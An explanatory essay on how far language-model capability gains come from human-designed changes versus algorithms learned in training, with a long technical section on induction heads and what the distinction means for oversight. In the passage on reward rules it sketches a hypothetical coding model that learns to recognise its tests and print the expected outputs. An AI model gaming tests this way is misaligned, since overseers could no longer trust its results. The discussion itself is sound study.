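# Capability gains from human-designed changes and from algorithms learned in training: what each means for oversight

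## What developers write and what training fills in

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Companies use these models to build chat assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents that write software or do research. People write only a small part of the model. They choose its structure, the text it learns from and the rule it learns by. An automatic process called training then sets the billions of numbers inside the model, and most of what it can do depends on those numbers.

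New models get better for two kinds of reason. Someone may have made a designed change, which is a modification to the structure, data, instructions or surrounding software that they could have described before trying it. Or training may have produced a learned algorithm, which is a procedure encoded in the model's parameters that nobody specified. A common argument holds that designed changes are easier to oversee because at least one person knows what changed. Whether that is right depends on how developers build a model and how much of the result they write themselves.

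Developers write rather little of what makes modern AI capable, according to Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that although modern AI may look from afar like ordinary software, a set of techniques each aimed at some capability, those techniques are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from a simpler and less interpretable process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, goes further in its explainer on emergent abilities, which says that people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm, and that what a new model can do is "discovered, not designed".

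### The empty network

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is convenient to follow from start to finish because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data, code and saved intermediate versions for every stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025). It is well behind the leading commercial models of 2026, whose developers publish much less. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, or parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in its calculations.

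The architecture is the fixed sequence of those calculations. Olmo 3 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The vocabulary has roughly 100,000 tokens. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads and a small feed-forward network. The attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each head scores how well the current token matches each earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and brings in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary.

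Developers specify that an attention head makes comparisons, and training determines what it compares. Karpathy's *microgpt*, a guide to a miniature language model that learns to spell first names, uses the name "emma" as an example. At the second "m", a head might learn to look for recent vowels, because that helps in predicting the next letter. It doesn't do this before training, when all the weights are small random numbers. Researchers have worked out what some trained heads do. The best-known case is induction heads, which continue sequences that occurred earlier in the text.

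Karpathy's program has 200 lines of code and 4,192 weights. Changing one number in the file widens the program's internal lists from 16 numbers to 32 and raises the count of weights to 14,528, without making the code any longer. Larger systems need more code, mainly for efficiency, but not in proportion to their weights. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes another Karpathy project that covers training, use and a chat interface in about 8,000 lines, and can produce a barely conversational model for about $100 of computing. Leading models have hundreds of billions of weights. A reviewer can learn from such code exactly how the weights will respond to data, but almost nothing about what they will compute after training.

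### Predicting the next token

Pretraining is the longest stage. The Olmo team assembled 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text, and trained the 32-billion-weight model on 5.5 trillion of them. The objective, which takes one line to write, is to give a higher probability at every position to the token that comes next in the text.

The measure of success is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, and that a model gives the right words these (invented) probabilities:

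| Text so far | Right next token | Probability given to it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.125 | 2.08 |

The average of the last column, 1.39, is the loss. In general,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it),

where N is the number of predicted tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this number cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e raised to the power of the loss, here 4, which means that the model did as well as one choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens each time.

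Gradient descent lowers the loss. For each weight, the training program calculates a gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch of text. Training Olmo 3's larger model used about 8 million tokens per batch and adjusted its 32 billion weights more than 600,000 times, with nobody choosing any single adjustment. In Karpathy's miniature, the loss starts at about 3.3, the value for random guessing among 26 letters and an end marker, and falls to about 2.37 after 1,000 steps.

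For large models the changes in loss look small. Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI measured these on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, kept out of training. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to about 47%. That shift alone does not indicate the new ability in mathematics. The scores are also hard to compare between companies, because a different tokenizer, dataset or training method gives a different score, as Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

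Training compute, the other standard measure, counts the arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token, which for Olmo 3 gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10^24. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said on social media that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. That is at most about a hundred times the Olmo 3 figure. The whole Olmo 3 run, including the later stages, used 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for about 56 days and cost about $2.75 million.

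CSET's description fits all this fairly well, but "discovered, not designed" leaves out how deliberately developers aim for particular abilities. After the main training run, the Olmo team trained the model on another 100 billion tokens selected to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents so that it could handle longer texts. The team grouped its tests by ability to see whether each change of data worked. Although the team didn't write a procedure for solving equations, it decided that the model should get better at solving them and knew which data it had added for that purpose.

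### From document completer to assistant

After pretraining, a model does little except continue documents. It often runs on without stopping, like autocomplete, according to a post from the machine-learning project PyTorch. Developers turn the model into an assistant through post-training, which had three steps for Olmo 3.

In supervised fine-tuning, the team replaced the documents with example conversations and kept training with the same algorithm. In preference tuning, it gave the model pairs of answers, one better than the other, and training raised the probability of the better one. In reinforcement learning, which came next, the model wrote its own answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scored them, and training made high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, divides this work between a generator,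 which produces the answers, and a trainer, which updates the weights. The generator uses most of the time and energy. The model learns from the generator's answers, so in this step people write the problems and the scoring rule but not the solutions.

Developers have less theory to go on here. For fine-tuning, the Olmo team tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment) in parallel and kept what worked best. The team says that reinforcement learning in particular still requires repeated experiments like this. So a person can choose a setting and record it exactly without having been able to predict its effect. Running time also matters. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, using the same recipe, and the resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, performed better.

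Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss reflects none of this, because developers measure it on the base model, before post-training begins. Kaplan compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o1, whose pretraining losses are almost the same. They score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so an overseer who looked only at loss would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 as more capable.

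### Abilities that need a prompt or a tool

After training, developers add two more layers that people can read and that leave the model's weights unchanged. The system prompt is text the developer places before every conversation, with instructions for how the model should behave. Scaffolding, or a harness, is ordinary software around the model that runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, stores notes, or starts several attempts at once.

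They can still change what the system is able to do, since the weights may contain an ability that isn't being used. CSET gives the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which made models much better at mathematical tasks with no further training. Tests without the phrase would have underestimated those models. Researchers call bringing out an ability this way elicitation. Raschka describes the whole pipeline similarly, saying that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it.

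Some evidence supports this picture. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compared six open base models with their post-trained versions, concludes that post-training changes how models read out what they already represent. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which correcting the prompt format raised scores more than reinforcement learning did. They also mention cases where meaningless rewards worked as well as correct ones, which can happen when the test questions were already in the earlier training data. A gain that appears at one stage may therefore depend a good deal on another. The Olmo team planned for this by adding worked reasoning to the data before post-training began, to prepare the model for the later stages.

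### Where a developer can step in

The Olmo 3 release advertises "intervention at any stage", and a commercial developer has at least as many opportunities to intervene in its own models. At each stage, the gaps in the developer's knowledge matter as much as its ability to intervene.

| Point | What a developer can do | What it may not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Choose architecture, tokenizer, data and objective; try them on small models | Whether the results hold at full size |
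| During pretraining | Watch the loss, save checkpoints, stop, go back, change the data | Which abilities come with a given loss |
| Between stages | Test a checkpoint, combine runs or discard them, refuse to continue | What later training will bring out |
| During post-training | Choose examples, problems and scoring rules; end the run | By what methods the model earns its scores |
| Around the finished model | Write the system prompt; grant or withhold tools and permissions | Which better prompts and scaffolding others will find |
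| At internal use or release | Limit who has access; keep the weights or publish them | What people will use it for |

The small models in the first row give limited information about what the full model will be able to do. The Olmo team ran its experiments on models with up to 1 billion weights, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. At that scale, models often do no better than chance on mathematics and code. The team therefore measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, which improves gradually even while the share of right answers is still flat. This helped the team choose between datasets, but it falls short of knowing the full model's abilities.

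The "developer" in the table is also not always a person. AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges. An AI agent may now propose a change, test it and write the description. The change is then recorded, but it is less certain that anyone understood it.

When a new model solves problems that the last one couldn't, its developer may have forecast its loss quite accurately. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for judging how strong a model will be after pretraining. Specific abilities are harder to predict. In a remark that thezvi quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of OpenAI's loss chart, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". If the gain came from a new tool, the developer can describe the tool fully,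 but a customer with access to the model might have built the same tool first. If it came from three more weeks of reinforcement learning, there may be very little to describe, but the developer could have stopped the run on any day. Whether the developer could have foreseen a gain, whether it could have said what the gain consisted of, and whether it could have held the model back until somebody had checked are therefore separate questions.

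## How to tell a designed change from a learned algorithm

A designed change is a change between two versions of a system that someone could have described before using it. A learned algorithm is one that nobody specified and that exists in the weights of a single version. A capability gain can involve both. Here, a capability gain means a rise in what a system can do on a stated task under stated conditions, such as solving more of a given set of 500 problems in one attempt each, without tools. "Better at mathematics" is too vague to count.

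Two lines show where each one sits:

weights = Train(architecture, data, objective, chance)

performance = Run(weights, prompt, scaffolding)

Chance covers the random starting weights and the order of the training data. People choose everything in the brackets except chance and the weights, and a designed change replaces one of those choices. A learned algorithm is somewhere in the weights, which are the output of the first line and an input to the second.

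### Authorship, timing and removal

Suppose two systems can add long numbers. One sends the sums to a calculator program, and the other works them out in its weights. Three tests distinguish them.

The authorship test is whether anyone wrote out the steps of the procedure. A programmer wrote the calculator's rule for carrying a digit. For the model that learned to add, programmers specified only how the weights should change after a wrong prediction. The timing test is whether a description of the procedure existed before the gain. Researchers may later work out how the weights add numbers, but by then the model has been adding for some time. The removal test is how someone would remove the ability. An engineer can delete the calculator by editing code, but removing the model's ability to add would require intervening on its weights, through further training or ablation (disabling a component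 inside the model).

A new architecture or dataset affects the weights a model learns, so removing it means editing a file and then training again. This still counts as removal by editing, because developers can see in the file what to take out, but the retraining can be very expensive. For Olmo 3, it could mean repeating most of a 56-day run.

### Same code, different weights

A developer could train two transformers with the same code, size and objective, one on ordinary documents and the other on documents whose tokens the developer has shuffled. The second model can still learn which words are common and which tend to appear together, since a document that mentions a goalkeeper is more likely to mention a penalty. But grammar doesn't help it predict the next word, and neither does an induction head, because the word that followed "penalty" last time is no more likely than any other word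 in the document to follow it now. A reviewer who compared the two models' code would find no difference, although one model can write an essay and the other produces incoherent text. The developer could describe the change of data in one line, but never described the procedures for writing essays, which the first model learned in training.

The opposite case is a transformer whose weights somebody sets by hand. Take a vocabulary of 26 letters, and represent each letter by a list of 26 numbers with a 1 in that letter's place and 0 elsewhere. An engineer sets all the attention and feed-forward weights to zero, so that the list passes through unchanged. The engineer then sets the output weights so that each letter gives a score of 10 to the next letter of the alphabet and 0 to the other 25. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, so after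 "c" the probability of "d" is

e^10 / (e^10 + 25) ≈ 0.999.

This model recites the alphabet, and the engineer's notes explain every step of the procedure. The procedure is designed according to the tests of authorship and timing, but it exists only in the weights, and removing it means changing them. If someone else trained a model of the same shape on strings of the alphabet, gradient descent might arrive at much the same weights, and inspecting the two files would not show which model was trained. Whether a procedure counts as learned therefore depends on its history. When the tests disagree, authorship should decide, and the removal test is better used to judge how hard a procedure will be to undo.

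Watching the hardware wouldn't show whether a capability came from a designed change or a learned algorithm. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes compares two computers running trained models of the same architecture, one predicting English words and the other predicting the pixels of images. Their processors carry out almost exactly the same operations, with different numbers. By contrast, a program that sorts a list and one that splits a signal into its frequencies would use their processors in completely different ways. Byrnes attributes this to the source code, which people wrote separately for the two ordinary programs but only once for both models.

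### Emergent and elicited abilities

People often call learned abilities "emergent". CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it is hard to predict from the parts, as with ant colonies and market prices. In that sense, everything a neural network can do is emergent. A 2022 paper mainly by Google researchers popularized a newer meaning, in which an ability is emergent if it is missing in smaller models and appears suddenly and unpredictably in larger ones. CSET's example is three-digit addition, where scores stayed low up to a certain scale and then jumped.

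A sudden jump in a score doesn't show whether the gain came from a designed change or a learned algorithm. The jump can depend on how answers are marked. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and only a perfect answer counts. As the probability per token rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Stanford researchers argued in 2023 that many reported jumps were of this kind, and found smooth improvement once they gave partial credit. Even if they were right about every case, a model's learned method for adding would still be a learned algorithm. Designed changes can also produce sudden gains. A model given a calculator may go from getting almost every long multiplication wrong to getting almost every one right in an afternoon.

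Elicitation, which brings out an ability the weights already support, causes a different confusion, because the ability may have been there for months before anyone saw it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) draws the boundary using "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. Post-training that makes those behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and post-training that enlarges the set is creation. The word "practically" is needed because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of tokens, so in a strict sense it can already write almost anything.

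Li and Liu use a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. At the optimum,

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z,

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and that right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. With β at 0.5, the success rate after training is 7%. At 0.2 it is 60%, and at 0.1 it is over 99%. That would look like a new ability on any benchmark, but the base model had a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 tries. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however small β is.

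The name of a training method doesn't show whether training created an ability or elicited one the model already had. Supervised fine-tuning can create an ability if its examples come from a stronger model or a long search, and reinforcement learning can merely elicit one. Researchers disagree about whether training today's reasoning models with rewards creates abilities or elicits them. Either way, the algorithm is learned rather than designed, because nobody wrote the steps of the solution. The instruction to "think step by step" is a designed change that elicits a learned algorithm.

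### Hard cases

| Case | Who specified it | Description before the gain | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An architecture that permits a procedure | People wrote the architecture; nobody wrote the procedure | Of the architecture only | Ablate the component, or edit and retrain |
| Curated data | People chose the texts; nobody wrote what the model does with them | Of the texts only | Drop the texts and retrain |
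| A reward that yields an unwanted habit | People wrote the scoring rule; nobody wrote the habit | Of the rule only | Correct the rule and train further |
| A prompt found by trial and error | Whoever typed it | Of the wording, but not of why it works | Delete the text |
| A learned rule rewritten as code | Nobody at first, then a programmer | Only for the rewritten version | Intervene on the weights, or delete the code |
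| A design that an AI proposed | The AI, with whoever adopted it | Yes, if the AI wrote one | Edit the code, and retrain if necessary |

Architectures differ in how much of the algorithm they leave to training. Byrnes doesn't regard an automated search for the number of layers or the learning rate as automated design, because the search only adjusts a few settings in an algorithm that people wrote and can read. A developer who adopts the settings it finds has still made a designed change. Attention leaves far more open, because training determines what each head compares. Some architectural changes fall in between because they are meant to make a particular procedure easier to learn. In the smeared-key experiment on induction heads, for example, the researchers had the procedure in mind, but the model still had to learn it in training.

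When developers curate training data, they can describe the change completely without describing the procedure the model learns from it. For example, a list of the algebra textbooks they added leaves out how the model now solves equations. The engineer James Betker, quoted by Willison (2024), concluded after training many generative models that the dataset determines how a model behaves, and that almost any model with enough weights and training time converges to the same point on the same data. This is a practitioner's impression, and models that behave alike may still work differently inside. If it is even roughly right, choosing data is the most powerful designed change available.

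A developer also designs the rule for giving rewards, but the method a model learns for earning them is a learned algorithm, and it may be one the developer didn't want. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the model learns to recognize the tests and print the expected outputs. This habit is a learned algorithm even though the rule rewards it, because the developer specified only the result, not the method. Correcting the rule doesn't remove the habit, which stays in the weights until further training changes them.

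A developer who tries 200 prompts and keeps the best one has made a designed change, since the text is readable, somebody chose it, and anyone can delete it. The developer could describe the prompt beforehand by quoting it, but couldn't forecast its score. This is why the definition requires a description before use but not a prediction. If it required a prediction, much ordinary machine-learning engineering wouldn't count as designed change, including the Olmo team's trials of learning rates.

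Procedures can also move between weights and code. Byrnes imagines a compiler (a program that translates source code into processor instructions) that could detect that 3 trillion weights imitate ordinary computer memory in a very roundabout way. It would replace them with code that uses the chip's real memory and runs perhaps a billion times faster. The original procedure would still have been learned, but installing the replacement would be a designed change, and the speedup would come from that change. Byrnes didn't expect such a compiler before artificial general intelligence.

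Designed changes seem more likely to become learned algorithms than the reverse. Paul Christiano argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that improvements in agents built from language models seem good for safety. A commenter on the post disagrees because the argument relies on developers continuing to break tasks into transparent steps, with simple interfaces that people can understand. The commenter expects more reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which would "internalize agentic computation". A planning loop that a programmer wrote this year might be a learned algorithm in next year's model, with no obvious change in what the system can do.

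A change can count as designed even if an AI proposed it. If an agent describes a new training objective and a company adopts it, it makes sense to call this a designed change, because the description existed first and engineers can revert the file. The agent's way of arriving at the objective was a learned algorithm. Otherwise the same code would change category depending on whether a person or an AI wrote it. But if AI proposals count, the existence of a description no longer guarantees that any person understands the change.

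### Where the ability comes from

Pachocki, CSET, Byrnes and Sutton agree that people write the learning process and that learning supplies most of the content. They differ on how much the human-written part contributes and what follows from that.

Pachocki, who sees most added methods as ways to harness a trained predictor, concludes that we should track progress in training better predictors. Like Kaplan, thezvi objects that this misses what happens after pretraining, which is "at least half the picture". OpenAI's own chart shows that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This is a strong objection to using pretraining loss as the only measure of progress, but a weaker one to the claim that ability comes mainly from training, because post-training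 also adjusts weights and, as in pretraining, nobody writes the resulting procedures.

CSET explains its phrase "discovered, not designed" by contrasting cars with bureaucracies. Engineers can more or less explain a car by studying its parts, and can replace a broken part with an identical one, but a bureaucracy doesn't work like that. Computer scientists have mostly tried to build software like cars, out of parts that they can modify separately with predictable effects, and have tended to see emergence as a source of bugs. In deep learning, emergence is how the system comes to work at all. Designed changes appeal to overseers largely because they seem to be like a car's parts, which people can understand and modify separately.

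Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives a historical reason to expect the learned part to keep growing. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build in their own understanding of the subject. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook this approach. Sutton concludes that people should build in only the methods for finding good approximations, and that the search itself should be "by our methods, not by us". This history is evidence against putting human knowledge of a subject into a system by hand, but not against designed algorithms in general. Sutton notes that the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search, with learning playing little part. Programmers had written that search procedure, and it improved with more computing power.

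Byrnes calls the two layers the outer algorithm, which does the training, and the inner algorithm, which training edits. In a system that learns to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm turns pixels into moves, and the outer one changes it so that it plays better. Byrnes argues that automated design suits procedures that are quick to run but far too complicated for people to write, such as recognizing a truck in a photograph. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles and may take weeks to run, so Byrnes expected people to go on designing them, as they had with every well-known one so far.

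An update to the post makes a partial exception for GPT-3, which in a sense learns things in its earlier layers and applies them in its later ones, an ability nobody programmed. Byrnes doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence, but it means that a learned algorithm can itself be a way of learning, which is hard to fit into an account with only two levels.

### Whether every gain is both

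One could object that this distinction is empty. People designed the training process behind every learned algorithm, and almost every designed change works through the model's weights. A prompt, for example, has no effect without a model that can process it.

The objection is right about systems, but we can still ask what differs between two of them. If the weights are the same and only one system has a calculator, the difference is a designed change. If the code and prompt are the same and the weights come from two points in one training run, the difference is what the model learned in between, since the only human decision was to continue training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* makes this type of comparison across many models with published weights. Among reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, general capability still rose over time,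 at about 52% of the speed of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This isolates progress made outside pretraining but doesn't separate designed from learned progress.

Comparison has a limit when two things change at once. Suppose that a developer retrains a model and rewrites its prompt, with these invented scores:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 20 | 22 |
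| New weights | 30 | 60 |

Together, the new prompt and the new weights add 40 points. If the developer changes the prompt first, it adds 2 points and the weights add 38. If the weights change first, they add 10 and the prompt adds 30. The prompt's contribution is therefore 2 or 30 points, depending on the order, and further testing would not show that either is the true figure. One can still say exactly what changed, but a claim that design accounts for some percentage of progress needs a stated baseline.

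### The case for designed changes as easier to oversee

With these definitions, the common argument has four premises:

1. Developers can anticipate designed changes, because they specify them first.
2. Developers can document designed changes, because a description exists.
3. Developers can gate designed changes, because someone decides to use them. (A gate is a point at which training, internal use or release stops until a stated condition is met.)
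4. Learned algorithms lack all three features: nobody specifies them first, no description comes with them, and nobody decides to use them.

If the premises hold, an overseer should prefer progress from design and worry most about progress from training. Byrnes compared a future in which people design an AI's learning algorithm with one in which an automated search finds it, and had "no idea" which would make safety easier.

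One reason to doubt the argument is that its premises describe the change, while an overseer mostly cares about the gain. The developer with 200 prompts had a full description of each one but did not know which would work. The fourth premise also leaves out the fact that a developer can stop a training run, or hold back the model, without knowing what the model has learned.

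## Induction heads and in-context learning

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, users found that they could teach the model a task by typing a few examples. Given three English words with their French translations, it would often translate a fourth. The weights didn't change, so what the model learned didn't carry over to the next conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning. They had noticed it in GPT-2, but GPT-3 drew wide attention to it and led researchers to study how to write prompts.

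Earlier researchers trained neural networks to learn from a few examples by reassigning the labels in every training sequence, so that a network could succeed only by using the examples in that sequence. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with language models, which learn in context even though nobody designed their architecture or training objective for it. Part of this ability comes from induction heads, probably the best-understood learned algorithm in language models.

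### How an induction head continues a sequence

Suppose each word in the text "Yesterday Ivo Brandt paid and Ivo" is one token. A model with an induction head will make "Brandt" a likely next word, even though this invented name is unlikely to have appeared in its training data. Two attention heads in different layers do this together.

The previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. Each position then holds information about both its own token and the previous one. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to positions where the previous token matches the current token. It copies the token at such a position to the output, which raises that token's probability.

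| Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Does the mark match the current token, "Ivo"? |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | none | no |
| Ivo | after "Yesterday" | no |
| Brandt | after "Ivo" | yes, so copy "Brandt" |
| paid | after "Brandt" | no |
| and | after "paid" | no |
| Ivo (current) | after "and" | no |

The procedure needs two layers because a head calculates each attention score from only two positions, the current one and the one it might attend to. Without the mark, the position of "Brandt" contains nothing that connects it with "Ivo".

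Researchers write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It works for any pair of tokens, so it isn't a stored table of common word pairs. To test for it, they give the model a string of random tokens twice in a row, so that knowledge of language doesn't help. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention, during the second copy, on the token that followed the current one in the first copy. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

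The written rule is a good but incomplete approximation of what the heads do. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealized versions. For the previous-token head, the idealized pattern prevented 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple exact-match rule prevented about 65%, and adding a rule that matches two tokens in a row prevented another 10%.

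Some of the remainder may be softer matching. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit of this kind can blend exact matches with shorter ones and with overall word frequencies. Engineers wrote similar blending rules, called smoothing, into the language models of earlier decades. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training always finds them. Some induction heads in GPT-2 seem to get the same behaviour in another way, by fetching the position of the earlier "Ivo" and moving one place forward.

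### A bump in the loss curve

The main evidence connecting these heads to in-context learning comes from Anthropic. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 transformers at many points in their training and carried out more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Some of the models had one to six layers and only attention heads, others of the same depth also had feed-forward networks, and a "full-scale" series ran from 13 million weights to 13 billion. To measure in-context learning without choosing particular tasks, the researchers compared how well a model predicts late and early in a text:

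in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token.

If the loss falls from 2.9 at the earlier position to 2.5 at the later one, the score is −0.4. The typical probability the model gives the right token is then about 1.5 times as high at the later position, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5.

In every model with at least two layers, the improvement was below 0.15 early in training, rose abruptly to about 0.4 and then stayed there. The jump came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. For the large models, this was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. The loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, briefly became steeper, leaving a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump and no induction heads, and never got much better at using context.

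Olsson and colleagues also looked at which predictions changed, using the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. During the bump, the model became much better at finishing the name in "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and an induction head would predict "Dursley" again.

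The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is strongest in the smallest models. When the researchers ablated (disabled) induction heads in attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Ablations also reduced it in small models with feed-forward networks, but the heads can interact with those networks, which makes a single head's contribution harder to judge. The paper includes no ablations for the full-scale models, because the computation required for a full set grows faster than model size.

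For those larger models, the evidence is mainly that the changes coincide, as observed in about 15 snapshots per training run. The paper acknowledges that a common cause could explain this. The bump may occur when a model first learns to combine its layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

The researchers found heads in the 13-billion-weight model that copied random sequences and also did something more abstract. One helped with translation by attending to the next word in the other language's version of a sentence. Another worked on invented lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines with the same combination of categories. These examples make it plausible that induction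 heads do more than copy, but they cover very few tasks.

A two-layer model and the 13-billion-weight model end up with about the same in-context learning score. The larger model predicts better everywhere, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out. The score therefore can't be capturing everything that impressed the users of GPT-3.

### The smeared-key experiment

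If induction heads cause the improvement, making them easier to form should make it come earlier. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a small change to the architecture. To score a match, an attention head turns the current token into a list of numbers, called a query, and each token it might attend to into another list, called a key. The score measures how well the two agree. In the modified models, each key is a mixture of a token's own key and the key of the token before it:

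new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1).

Here j is the position in the text, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that training sets separately for each head. If a head learns s = 0.1, nine-tenths of its key for "Brandt" comes from the key for "Ivo". At the second "Ivo", a head that matches the current token to similar ones will therefore attend to "Brandt". The formula replaces the previous-token head, so the model needs only one layer to do this.

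Unlike ordinary one-layer models, those with smeared keys went through the bump and acquired in-context learning. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than otherwise identical models without them. This is better evidence than the heads and the ability appearing at the same time, because the researchers changed one part of the mechanism and both changed as a result. However, they tested the change only on models with one and two layers, and they conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large improvement, so other mechanisms may also contribute in larger models.

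The smeared key is a designed change that supplies half of a learned algorithm. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, it adds one formula and 12 numbers. The model learned the other half in training, which is to match the query to the mixed key and copy the result. Training could instead have set s to 1 and ignored the previous token. The researchers could predict the effect because they had already worked out the circuit in trained models. A reviewer in 2019 would have understood every symbol in the formula but had little reason to expect that one-layer models would start to learn from context.

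*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports a less deliberate case in models of up to 3 billion weights. In depth growing, developers save computation by starting with a shallow network. Several times during training, they duplicate a block of layers and let the copies train separately. The team grew a model from 4 layers to 36 and compared it with one that had 36 layers from the start, training both on the same 100 billion tokens. Growing saved an estimated 26% of the training computation.

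Copying layers also multiplied the induction heads. The twelve strongest in the grown model came from only four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of them came from just two. Developers who copy layers to save money therefore also copy whatever procedures those layers have learned. The finished model made more use of context, and its lead on a set of school mathematics problems widened as the prompt included more examples.

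### Why the circuit appears suddenly

Training changes the weights in small steps, so an abrupt new ability needs an explanation. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for an explanation in two-layer models with only attention heads. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, followed by a character for the model to label. They developed a method called clamping, which fixes part of the calculation in its finished form from the start of training so that they can watch the model learn the rest.

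They identified three parts that the circuit needs: marking each token with its predecessor, matching the current token to those marks, and copying the result to the output. A simplified calculation shows why needing all three would produce a jump. Suppose the circuit's strength is a × b × c, where each number is the strength of one part. If all three are at 0.1, the circuit's strength is 0.001, and doubling a adds only another 0.001. If b and c are already at 1, the same change in a takes the circuit from 0.1 to 0.2. Gradient descent therefore makes slow progress at first, but improving each part increases the benefit of improving the others. When they clamped two of the parts, the model learned the third smoothly.

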